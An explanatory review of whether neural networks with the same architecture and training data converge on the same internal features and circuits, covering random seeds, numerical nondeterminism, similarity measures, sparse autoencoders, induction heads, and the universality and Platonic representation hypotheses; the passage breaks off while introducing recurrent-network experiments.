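# How far neural networks with the same architecture and data learn different features and algorithms

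## What can differ between two runs, and how their insides are compared

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training starts from random weights, feeds the network examples in small batches and, after each batch, shifts the weights slightly to reduce a measure of error, called the loss. Because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random, training one design twice on the same data produces two different sets of weights, but the two networks usually score about the same. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers of one design from different random starting weights. Their accuracies on photographs not used in training all fell between 58.65% and 58.84%.

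The four networks may reach their answers in different ways even though their scores are equal. This matters most to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out which computations a trained network carries out. If separate runs produce the same internal parts, an explanation of one network holds for others of its kind; otherwise, researchers have to examine each network afresh.

### What a seed fixes and what it leaves open

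A seed is the number that starts the fixed formula a computer uses to produce random numbers, and the same seed always gives the same sequence of draws. When a language model is trained, the seed usually sets the initial weights and the order of the data, although what "order" covers depends on the code. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, assembled ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, all on one collection of English documents. Their code shuffles whole documents before packing them into sequences of 2,049 tokens (words or pieces of words). A new seed therefore changes which documents appear together in a sequence, so they prefer the term "batch composition" to "data order". Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, worked with models whose seed sets both initial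 weights and data order, and trained additional runs that share only one of the two to separate their effects.

Setting a random seed does not control rounding. Computers store weights with a limited number of digits. With three digits, for example, 1230 + 23.4 is rounded from 1253.4 to 1250. Because digits are lost, the order of addition can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the example of (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰, which a computer evaluates as 0, while it evaluates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. In the same post, adding the same eight numbers in shuffled orders produced 102 different totals.

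The order of addition can change from run to run because graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums across many cores. In some operations, each core adds its share to a common total as soon as it finishes, so the order depends on timing. Thinking Machines notes that a language model's forward pass, the computation that turns an input into an output, uses no such operations. The main place they occur in language models is the backward pass of FlashAttention, a fast implementation of the part of the model called attention. The backward pass runs only in training and computes how to change each weight. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), a documentation page for a widely used training library, lists four implementations of attention, three of which have a nondeterministic backward pass by default. Users can force deterministic computation, but it is often slower. Even then, PyTorch does not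 guarantee identical results across software releases or hardware platforms.

### Three degrees of kinship

Two models with the same design and training data can be related in three ways. Shared-base models are the closest: developers train two copies of the same pretrained weights further, for instance on the same examples in a different order. Chang and colleagues call such pairs "MZ twins", after monozygotic (identical) twins, because both models inherit everything that pretraining produced. Same-seed reruns share no trained weights. Each is pretrained from scratch with the same initial weights and the same data in the same order, so only hardware, software and rounding can make them differ. Sibling runs share the design and the data but not the seed, so they differ before the first training step.

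Rerunning training from the same seed can produce very different weights. Chang and colleagues started three runs of a language model with one billion weights from the same seed, code and settings. After the first step, the runs differed by about 2.5 millionths of the size of the weights, and after 100 steps by about 2%. They also carried a rerun through all 69,369 steps of pretraining. Its final distance from the original, divided by the size of the original's weights, was 1.34, against 1.42 for two sibling runs. Two unrelated lists of a billion numbers, seen as arrows from the same point, are almost exactly at right angles, and if the arrows are equally long, their tips are √2 ≈ 1.41 lengths apart. Siblings are thus about as far from each other as unrelated weights would be, and the rerun ended 94.4% as far from the original. A change of hardware does not explain the gap, since a second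 rerun on the same type of machine as the first rerun ended almost as far from that first rerun (93.5%).

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed the noise altogether to see how little it takes. They trained small image classifiers deterministically, copied a network, altered one copy slightly and trained both copies on identical batches. To decide whether the copies had reached the same solution, they moved in a straight line from one final set of weights, θ, to the other, θ′, and recorded the loss barrier, the largest rise in loss L along the way:

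barrier = max over α between 0 and 1 of L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′)

A barrier near zero means that both copies lie in the same valley of the loss. Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a high barrier. The same change had much less effect when made only 0.5% of the way through training, and pretrained networks tolerated changes orders of magnitude larger than freshly initialised ones did. This helps explain why shared-base models form a separate class, since they diverge only after the most sensitive stage of training. For some language models, however, more pretraining made later fine-tuning less stable.

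### The parts of a network

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer reads from the vector and adds its own result to it. The running total is called the residual stream. The layers contain two kinds of component, attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). For every token, an attention head computes how much weight to give to each earlier token and brings information over from them in those proportions. The table of proportions is the head's attention pattern. An MLP works on one token at a time and consists of hidden units, or neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network's activations are the values it computes for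 a given input, while its weights stay the same for all inputs.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of activations. An example is the presence of a curve in a picture. A circuit is a group of features, together with the weights that connect them, that carries out one computation. Much of this vocabulary comes from *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020), which also proposed that analogous features and circuits form across different models. This proposal is known as the universality hypothesis.

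In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguish two versions of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality holds that all models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. Weak universality holds that common principles limit networks to one family of features and circuits, but which members a given network learns is somewhat arbitrary. A measured mismatch between two similarly trained networks is evidence against strong universality but not against weak universality, because the networks may have learned different members of the same family. To test weak universality, researchers need to know the family, which is why tests so far have mostly used small networks trained on mathematical tasks, where researchers can list the possible solutions.

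### Why raw weights do not compare

The distances between weights reported above have a serious limitation, because networks with very different weights can compute exactly the same function. The simplest reason is that the numbering of hidden units is arbitrary.

Two networks can compute the same function even though their raw weights look nearly opposite. Suppose a network has two inputs, two ReLU units and one output. Unit A has input weights (2, −1), unit B has (−1, 2), and the output is A's activation minus twice B's. For the input (3, 2), unit A gives 2·3 − 1·2 = 4, unit B gives −1·3 + 2·2 = 1, and the output is 4 − 2·1 = 2. If we swap the two units and let each keep its incoming and outgoing weights, the hidden activations change from (4, 1) to (1, 4) and the outgoing weights change from (1, −2) to (−2, 1). The output is still −2·1 + 1·4 = 2, and it stays the same for any other input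 too. But if we write out the six weights of each network as a list, the cosine of the angle between the lists is −0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction and −1 the opposite one.

A layer of n units has n! such orderings, or about 10¹⁵⁰ for the 96-unit first layer in the classifiers of Li and colleagues. With ReLU units, doubling all the weights into a unit and halving all the weights out of it also leaves the network's output unchanged.

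Where no nonlinear function stands between two layers, even more changes to the weights leave the network's function unchanged. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) gives the example of a network that only multiplies by two matrices, f(x) = W₂W₁x. For any rotation O, the network W₂O⁻¹·OW₁x computes the same function, because O⁻¹ undoes O. Suppose the activation after the first matrix is (2, 1) and the next layer's weights are (3, 4), so the output is 3·2 + 4·1 = 10. Rotating the activation by about 53 degrees, using the matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), gives (0.4, 2.2). Rotating the next layer's weights in the same way gives (−1.4, 4.8). The output is still −1.4·0.4 + 4.8·2.2 = −0.56 + 10.56 = 10. Each new coordinate is a mixture of both old ones, so no renumbering of the units would show that the two networks compute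 the same function.

A ReLU removes this freedom. Applied to the activation (2, −1), it gives (2, 0). The rotation above turns (2, −1) into (2, 1), which the ReLU leaves unchanged because it has no negative entry, so the later layers receive different information. Such a layer has a privileged basis, which means that its individual units are meaningful and rotating them arbitrarily does harm. Brown and colleagues tested this on an image classifier with 92% accuracy. They randomly rotated a layer's output just before the nonlinear function, froze that layer and retrained the ones after it. They then repeated this layer by layer. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and the error rose about as much as if the rotated layers had never been trained.

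The differences a comparison has to allow for therefore depend on where in the network the activations are measured. For MLP neurons, it has to allow for a different numbering. The residual stream has no obvious unit-by-unit operation, so it is natural to allow for a rotation there, although some transformers concentrate unusually large values in a few coordinates.

Kwok and colleagues tested whether renumbering alone could explain the divergence in *The Butterfly Effect*. They reordered the neurons of one copy to match the other as closely as possible, but the barriers did not fall. They conclude that the copies had learned different functions, though they concede that a better reordering than the one their algorithm found might exist. The concession seems minor, because the same algorithm does lower barriers between networks that start from different weights, which should be harder to match.

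### Measures of similarity

Most methods compare activations, not weights. Researchers feed the same N inputs to both networks and record the activations of a chosen layer in two tables, X and Y, with one row per input and one column per unit. They then subtract each column's mean.

The basic tool is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

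Here u·v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. When u and v are columns of X and Y, after subtracting each column's mean, their cosine equals the ordinary correlation between the two units, the measure Li and colleagues used.

To compare whole layers one has to decide which unit goes with which. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing p with the highest total similarity s:

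maximise Σᵢ s(i, p(i)) over all pairings p

Suppose unit 1 of one network has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to units 1 and 2 of the other, and unit 2 has similarities of 0.8 and 0.1. Picking the best partner for each unit separately matches both to unit 1. The Hungarian algorithm, which matches units one-to-one to maximize total similarity, pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 1, because 0.8 + 0.8 exceeds 0.9 + 0.1. One-to-one matching can also mislead. Li and colleagues give the example of a network that uses six units for human faces and another that covers the same range with five. The sixth unit gets an almost unrelated partner, although neither network lacks anything the other has.

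Orthogonal Procrustes looks for the best rotation in place of the best pairing:

minimise ‖XO − Y‖² over all matrices O with OᵀO = I

The condition restricts O to rotations and reflections. The solution comes from the singular value decomposition, a standard factorisation of a matrix. If XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, then O = UVᵀ. A natural score for the fit is the explained variance, 1 − ‖Y − XO‖² / ‖Y‖². It is 1 for a perfect fit, 0 for a fit only as good as always guessing the mean, and negative for a worse one. Because O has many free entries, careful researchers fit it on one set of inputs and compute the score on another.

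Centered kernel alignment (CKA) avoids the search for a correspondence. It asks whether the two networks treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. The table XXᵀ holds the similarity of every input to every other in the first network, YYᵀ does so for the second, and linear CKA is the cosine similarity between these two tables. An equivalent form is quicker to compute:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

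where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. Kwok and colleagues report the corresponding angle, which runs from 0 for matching activations to π/2 for unrelated ones.

| Measure | Differences it ignores | Differences it registers |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of two units | Strength of response | Any reordering or rotation |
| One-to-one matching | Order of the units | Rotations; units without a counterpart |
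| Orthogonal Procrustes | Order, rotation, reflection | Overall scale; stretching of some directions more than others |
| Linear CKA | Order, rotation, reflection, overall scale, number of units | Stretching of some directions more than others |

These choices can change the conclusion about the same pair of networks. Suppose each network has a layer with two units. The first unit is identical in both networks and has a variance of 100. The second has a variance of 1 and responds to something different in each network. One-to-one matching on correlations gives 1 for the first pair and 0 for the second, an average of 0.5. The explained variance after the best rotation is 98%, and CKA is 0.9999. Half of the features differ, but the last two scores are still close to their maximum because these measures give more weight to directions with higher variance. A high score on such a measure shows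 that the high-variance directions agree, but it is little evidence about the low-variance ones. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* that CKA and related measures can mislead in comparisons across seeds.

One method avoids the problem of coordinates by comparing attention patterns. A pattern consists of the attention weights between tokens, and the tokens are the same in both networks, so no rotation is needed. For each head in one run, the method takes the cosine similarity between its pattern and that of every head in the same layer of another run, averages over a fixed set of prompts, and keeps the highest value. The head's stability is the mean of these highest values over all the other runs. Two heads in one run may have the same best match in another, so high stability does not imply a one-to-one correspondence. The score also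 measures only where a head takes information from, not what it writes into the residual stream.

### Sparse autoencoders

All of these measures compare units or whole spaces, and neither need coincide with features. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it a poor unit of meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller-scale network that researchers train on a model's activations in order to split them into more interpretable pieces. It rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

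z = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

The encoder W_enc holds one detecting direction for each dictionary entry, or latent, and computes how strongly x matches it. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, which makes the code z sparse. The decoder W_dec holds one writing direction per latent, multiplies each by that latent's value in z, and adds the results to give the reconstruction x̂. The constants b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets. Training adjusts all of these to reduce the reconstruction error. An older variant replaces TopK with a ReLU and adds an L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the values in z, to the loss.

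Sparsity affects which directions the dictionary contains. Suppose the activation is (3, 4). With the dictionary directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the SAE needs two active latents, with values 3 and 4. With the direction (0.6, 0.8) in the dictionary, one latent of value 5 reconstructs the vector exactly. The L1 penalty favours this solution because 5 is less than 3 + 4, and TopK with k = 1 favours it too. If (0.6, 0.8) occurs often in the data, training will tend to give it its own dictionary entry. The standard recipe fixes the length of every decoder direction at 1, because otherwise training could lower the L1 penalty without making z sparser, by shrinking z and lengthening the decoder directions to match.

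The dictionary is usually much larger than the vector it describes. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used 32,768 latents for one layer of a language model with 160 million weights. An SAE is itself a neural network with a seed, and its latents have no natural order, since shuffling the rows of the encoder and the columns of the decoder in the same way doesn't change its function. Paulo and Belrose therefore match the latents of two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, once by the cosine similarity of their encoder directions and once by that of their decoder directions. They count a latent as shared if both matchings give it the same partner and both similarities reach 0.7. By this standard, two SAEs trained on the same activations of the same model disagree on many latents, so a mismatch between the dictionaries of two sibling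 networks may come from the SAEs rather than the networks.

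## The view that separate runs converge on the same features and circuits

The boldest statement of this view is the universality hypothesis. Olah and colleagues based it on image classifiers and extended it to networks trained on different tasks. They deliberately stated it strongly, and compared it with the three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of those claims survive in modern cell theory, but the third turned out to be badly wrong.

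Olah and colleagues start from the widely accepted finding that the first layer of vision networks trained on natural images learns Gabor filters, which respond to edges at a particular angle. They see no reason why only first-layer features should recur across networks if later layers also contain meaningful features. If the same features do recur, they argue, it would be natural for those features to connect in the same ways.

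The researchers found two such features in four network architectures. Curve detectors respond to a curved boundary in one orientation. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. The high-low frequency detectors are stronger evidence because the researchers had not thought of them before seeing them in a network. Both features also appeared in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet, the usual dataset.

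The evidence for shared circuits was thinner. Olah and colleagues worked out how a curve detector in one network, InceptionV1, operates by examining its weights. At each point along the curve, it adds the responses of simpler curve detectors with a similar orientation and subtracts the responses of those with the opposite orientation. They had not shown that the same weights recur in other networks, and they called their evidence for universality "anecdotal". They also warned that correlated responses are weak evidence that two neurons detect the same thing, because a detector of fur and a detector of dogs' bodies would respond to many of the same photographs.

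### Induction heads

The best-known example in language models is the induction head, an attention head that continues a repeated sequence. Suppose a text contains "the cat" and later "the" again. A head in an earlier layer adds to each position a record of the token before it, so the position of "cat" has a record of "the". At the second "the", the induction head attends to the position with that record and makes "cat" a more likely next token. The induction head needs the earlier head's output, so the circuit takes at least two layers.

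Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found that induction heads form early in training in language models of every size they studied, except one-layer models. The heads form during a short period when the training loss shows a visible bump and the models gain most of their ability to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones.

This regularity plausibly comes from the structure of the data, since text repeats itself and any good predictor can use that repetition. *Predicting the Formation of Induction Heads* supports this with experiments on natural and synthetic data. A simple equation based on batch size and context size predicts when the heads form, and their formation depends strongly on how often pairs of tokens repeat and how reliably the second token follows the first.

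### Why training might lead to one solution

The fullest argument for convergence comes from Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that networks trained on different data, even on images and on text, are converging on a shared statistical model of the world. They give three reasons:

- Each task rules out some internal representations, so fewer representations serve many tasks than serve a few. Predicting text from the whole internet amounts to a very large number of tasks.
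- Small networks may all miss the best solution, each in its own way, while larger ones are more likely to reach it.
- Training favours simple solutions, and more strongly in larger networks.

For runs that share an architecture and data, the case for convergence depends mostly on the third reason, the networks' preference for simple solutions. Huh and colleagues concede that two networks can give the same answers on the training data and still represent that data differently. They rely on the preference for simplicity to rule this out, which works only if one solution is clearly simpler than the rest.

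They also work out an idealised case. A network receives pairs of observations and learns to tell those that occurred close together from random pairs. It turns each observation a into a vector f(a), and the best possible network satisfies

f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If a pair occurs ten times as often as chance would produce, the logarithm is about 2.3. Apart from the constant, the right-hand side depends only on the world, so every ideal learner arrives at the same similarities. If images and captions record the same events one for one, a network learns the same similarities from either. But the equation fixes only the inner products between vectors, and rotating all the vectors together leaves these unchanged, so two ideal learners need not have matching individual neurons.

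Huh and colleagues tested the idea on 78 vision models and found that those which solved more tasks had representations more similar to each other. They then compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each pair, they found the picture's ten nearest neighbours in the vision model's representations and the caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model's, and counted how many matched. Better language models had a larger overlap, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. That is an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 shared neighbours by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong or weak agreement.

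### Later tests of the Platonic hypothesis

Similarity scores can rise with model size for reasons unrelated to shared content. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point to two. CKA gives unrelated representations a higher score as they get wider relative to the number of inputs. And researchers often report the best score over all pairs of layers, which favours deeper models because they offer more pairs. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times, recomputed the best score each time, and took a high quantile τ of the results as the new zero:

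calibrated score = max[(score − τ) / (1 − τ), 0]

With a τ of 0.3, a raw score of 0.4 becomes 0.14 after calibration. Over 204 pairs of models, calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, and found little evidence that the overall geometry converges.

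Other researchers disagree about whether convergence is only local or also global. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) linked all the inputs in the shortest possible tree for each model, then compared the trees of two models. The overlap rose with model size even after calibration, which they interpreted as global convergence, but the result weakened when they also required the lengths of the links to agree. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) object that about 88% of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the trees mostly repeat the local test. They also argue that calibrating the best score over all layers can remove a real trend in CKA. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction, and they regard global convergence as an open question.

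The neighbour test also has a weakness. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke and colleagues, 2026) found that the overlap collapses on larger sets of inputs if the number of neighbours stays the same. Shi and colleagues trace this at least partly to scale, because with more inputs the ten nearest neighbours lie closer together and the models have to agree on finer distinctions.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models converge on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that part of the apparent convergence may come from spurious correlations.

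Most of these tests compare models that differ in design and data. Sibling runs share both, so they should agree more. But two networks can place the same pictures close together using different features, so agreement about neighbours doesn't show that their features match. Sibling runs may not even agree on distances. Shi and colleagues analysed a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input with one matrix and restores it with another. The second matrix can undo a stretch as well as a rotation, so the reconstruction error alone doesn't determine the distances. They prove that the training procedure determines whether distances agree across runs, although several of their predictions failed on trained networks that didn't meet the theorems' assumptions.

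### Evidence from sibling runs

If strong universality holds, every feature in one run should have a counterpart in any other run, after allowing for renumbering or rotation. The weights between counterparts should match too. Networks that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, should all use the same algorithm, whether that is the Clock algorithm or another. Each attention head should have a consistent counterpart in every other run. Huh and colleagues' arguments also imply that the match should improve with network size and training.

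The evidence on size and training concerns outputs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, took five of the PolyPythias runs at each of the five sizes and compared their probabilities for the next token. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions p and q are identical and grows as they differ:

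KL(p, q) = Σ p(token) log [p(token) / q(token)]

Agreement between the runs went through four phases:

| Training steps | Agreement between runs | What the models do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Almost constant | Give all tokens similar probabilities |
| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | Learn how frequent each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | Begin to use context |
| From 2,000 | Rises slowly in larger models | Form induction heads |

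The loss fell throughout, so in the third phase the runs became less alike even as they got better at predicting text. Only the larger models clearly converged again. Runs of the smallest models agreed about as much at the end of training as at the start, when all of them were guessing almost at random. This fits the claim that capacity helps convergence, although the largest model had only 410 million weights. The recovery was also uneven across tokens. Runs agreed well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the", but less well on nouns and verbs. On rare tokens, they agreed less at the end of training than before it. One explanation consistent with the convergence view is that the data contain too little information about rare tokens to single out one solution.

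Smith, Reddy and Schwab, in *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, report a similar trend in a model with 1.7 billion weights. The output distributions of variants with different initial weights, data order or subsets of the data became more similar over training. Neither study examined the networks' internals.

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, studied the internal organisation of four sibling runs, though only in outline. The model was a transformer with three million weights, two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. For each head, they considered small random changes to its weights and measured whether the changes that harm the model overall also make a particular next token less likely. If they do, the head helps to predict that token. This gives 16 numbers per token, one for each head. The researchers then mapped the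 tokens, placing those with similar numbers close together.

All four maps have the same overall shape. Word beginnings, word endings and repeated sequences occupy similar regions, and tokens that follow a run of spaces form a protruding "fin". Wang and colleagues describe an "astonishing degree of universality". However, the fin's tokens broke away from the main body during training in two of the runs but not in the other two. The researchers compared the runs mainly by looking at the maps and accompanying curves. In the run they examined most closely, 95% of the variance lay along a single axis, from tokens that most heads promote to tokens that most heads suppress. Much of the similarity between runs may therefore be very coarse.

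The same four runs show the induction circuit in more detail. Each entry below gives a head's layer and number, counted from zero.

| Run | Heads that attend to the previous token | Head that attends to the current token | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

All four runs learned the circuit, but two use two induction heads and two use one. This is a real difference, because renumbering the heads cannot remove it. The numbers that label the heads also differ between runs, but this does not matter because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

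In the oldest and most direct test of individual features, Li and colleagues looked for a match in one image classifier for each unit in another. The best pairs in the early layers had correlations close to 1. The share of units with no match above a correlation of 0.5 was 17% in the first layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth. Mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, gave similar results. The recurrence of edge filters in the first layer is therefore poor evidence that individual units in later layers also recur.

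Some units with no single match in the other network may correspond to a group of units there. To test this, Li and colleagues predicted each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 units was enough for a good prediction, and in the second, 2.5 units did almost as well as the full set. They conclude that the two networks span the same small subspaces with different individual units, which is a weaker kind of convergence than sharing individual features. From the third layer on, predictions were poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues could not tell whether the networks had learned different things or the fitting procedure had missed the correspondence.

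## The view that separate runs build different interiors

The argument for divergence starts with the loss, which depends only on a network's outputs. Two networks with equally good outputs therefore get the same loss, even if they compute those outputs differently. Large networks usually have more weights than the data can determine, so many settings of the weights fit the data about equally well. Training starts from random weights, and small differences early on decide which of these settings a run reaches. Huh and colleagues rely on a preference for simple solutions, but this would make runs converge only if it favoured one setting over all the others.

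### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues put this argument in general terms in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A problem is underspecified if it has many equally good solutions. For example, the equation x + y = 10 is underspecified because it has two unknowns and only one constraint. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different networks that score about equally on new examples of the same kind as the training data.

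They illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. Its two unknowns are the rate β at which infected people pass on the disease and the number of days D for which they stay infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine this difference but not β or D individually. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, so both pairs fit the early data. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak under the first pair and less than 5% under the second. In D'Amour and colleagues' simulations, the fitted pair depended on the starting value of D.

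Features can be interchangeable in the same way. Many genetic variants are so strongly correlated that a model predicting a medical trait can use any one of them in place of the others. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models of eye pressure, each using a different choice of variants from the same correlated clusters. The models did about equally well on British people, whose data they were trained on, but their performance varied much more on people from other backgrounds.

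In one study, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, from different seeds. On ordinary test photographs, the average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary photographs predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones poorly. On the ordinary photographs, two of the networks gave different answers for 16% of the images on average.

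Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same data can also learn different features when their random seeds differ. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that the share of latents with a match in an SAE from another seed fell from 92% to 54% as the dictionary grew from 512 to 32,768 latents.

### How little separates two runs

Underspecification allows runs to differ, but it doesn't explain what sends them to different solutions. In the butterfly-effect experiments, Kwok and colleagues tested this by changing one of two identical copies of a small classifier, ResNet-20. They either took a small extra training step on a different batch of images or added random noise to the weights. At the start of training, extra steps as small as 0.01% of the size of the initial weights produced high barriers. The single-weight change that separated the copies was even smaller, far below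 the noise that ordinary hardware adds. Random noise also produced high barriers at the start, so the sensitivity comes mainly from the network's untrained state rather than the direction of the change.

This sensitivity drops early in training and then keeps falling. After the halfway point, only changes about 10% as large as the initial weights led to any barrier. Kwok and colleagues also tried to make the start of training less sensitive. A wider and shallower network helped, as did a slower increase in the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. But combining the two did not remove the barriers.

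They measured the divergence in four ways:

- **Distance between the weights.** It grew during training, though not exponentially, as a simple model of chaos would imply.
- **Loss barrier.** In the image classifiers, higher barriers went with larger distances. Fine-tuned language models showed little or no such relationship.
- **Loss barrier after renumbering the neurons.** It was no lower than the ordinary barrier.
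- **Angle between the activations of the last block of layers, based on CKA.** It was larger after earlier and bigger changes, and it rose with the barrier.

The first two measures can conflict. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a larger pretrained classifier, the copies ended about 40 units apart in weight space, but the barrier between them was 0.00. A large distance between weights is therefore poor evidence that two runs found different solutions. Activations are more informative. Among the ResNet-20 pairs, averaging the outputs of two copies gave higher accuracy when their activations were less alike, which suggests the copies made different mistakes. Fine-tuned vision transformers did not show this pattern.

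The barrier is a limited measure because it follows a straight line. Kwok and colleagues cite work suggesting that curved paths of low loss connect most or all low points, so the picture of separate valleys may be misleading. The argument for divergence still holds, because a connected region of equally good solutions contains many different networks, and the loss does little to determine which one a run reaches.

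Language models show signs of the same early divergence. In Chang and colleagues' same-seed reruns, tiny numerical differences were enough to start it. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), plots of one layer's activations looked markedly different across seeds early in pretraining and stayed different.

### Whether the neurons carry the same information

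Weights and barriers give only indirect evidence about what neurons represent. Wang, Hu and colleagues compared neurons' responses directly in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018). They wrote each neuron's responses to a set of inputs as a vector, and described a group of neurons by the span of its vectors, which is all their weighted sums. The next layer receives only weighted sums of neurons, so two groups with the same span can pass on the same information.

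Suppose two neurons in one network respond to three inputs with x₁ = (1, 0, 0) and x₂ = (0, 1, 0), and two neurons in the other respond with y₁ = (1, 0, 0) and y₂ = (1, 1, 0). Neuron x₂ equals neither y₁ nor y₂, but x₁ = y₁ and x₂ = y₂ − y₁, so the two pairs have the same span and count as a match.

Real networks never match exactly, so Wang and colleagues allowed an error. A neuron with response vector z passes if

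distance from z to the other group's span ≤ ε‖z‖

With ε = 0.3, for instance, the other group must reproduce at least 91% (1 − 0.3²) of the neuron's squared response. To find the largest match, the algorithm starts with all the neurons in one layer of each network and removes any that fail the test. It then tests the remaining neurons against the smaller groups, and repeats until none fail. The score is the share of neurons left.

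Wang and colleagues trained five networks from different starting weights for each of several designs. The score for how well layers matched across networks was very low for most convolutional layers, which do most of the computation in these classifiers, and almost zero in deep networks. Layers near the input and output often matched better, which they attribute to the networks sharing the same input images and correct outputs. Even in these layers, they found very few matches between single neurons or small groups.

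The test is strict because each neuron either passes or fails, and each removal makes it harder for the remaining neurons to pass. Even if weighted sums of the other network's neurons reproduced every neuron to 80%, the score at ε = 0.3 would be zero. Two networks can therefore score low and still agree strongly in the high-variance directions that dominate CKA. Wang and colleagues left open whether the networks had learned different representations or the measure was poor.

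A less strict measure leads to a similar conclusion about single neurons. Brown and colleagues paired the neurons of two classifiers one to one and averaged the correlations between partners. They repeated this in networks up to 32 times as wide as the original, because infinitely wide networks should be identical apart from the numbering of their neurons. The average correlation hardly changed with width, even though the loss barrier after renumbering fell. The barrier also fell without renumbering, and wider networks were harmed less when their weights were averaged with those of a random network. Brown and colleagues conclude that wide networks are more robust to noise, and that low barriers overstate how similar their neurons are. This doesn't weaken the evidence from the high barriers in the butterfly-effect experiments.

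Except in the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones, so by this measure training made the individual neurons less alike. Brown and colleagues raised the match considerably by copying the first two blocks of layers from one network into the other and freezing them before training the rest. Some of the divergence in later layers may therefore come from differences in the early ones.

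### Recurrent networks with similar dynamics and different weights

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, compared the same networks at several levels. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a hidden state, a vector that it updates at each step:

hₜ = tanh(W_h hₜ₋₁ + W_x xₜ + b)

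In this equation, xₜ is the input, W_h and W_x are weight matrices, b is an offset, and tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. The researchers trained 50 networks from different starting weights on each of four tasks: remembering the last nonzero input on each of several channels, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, producing sine waves, and tracking a position from speed and direction. They stopped training at a fixed loss for each task so that the networks performed about equally well.

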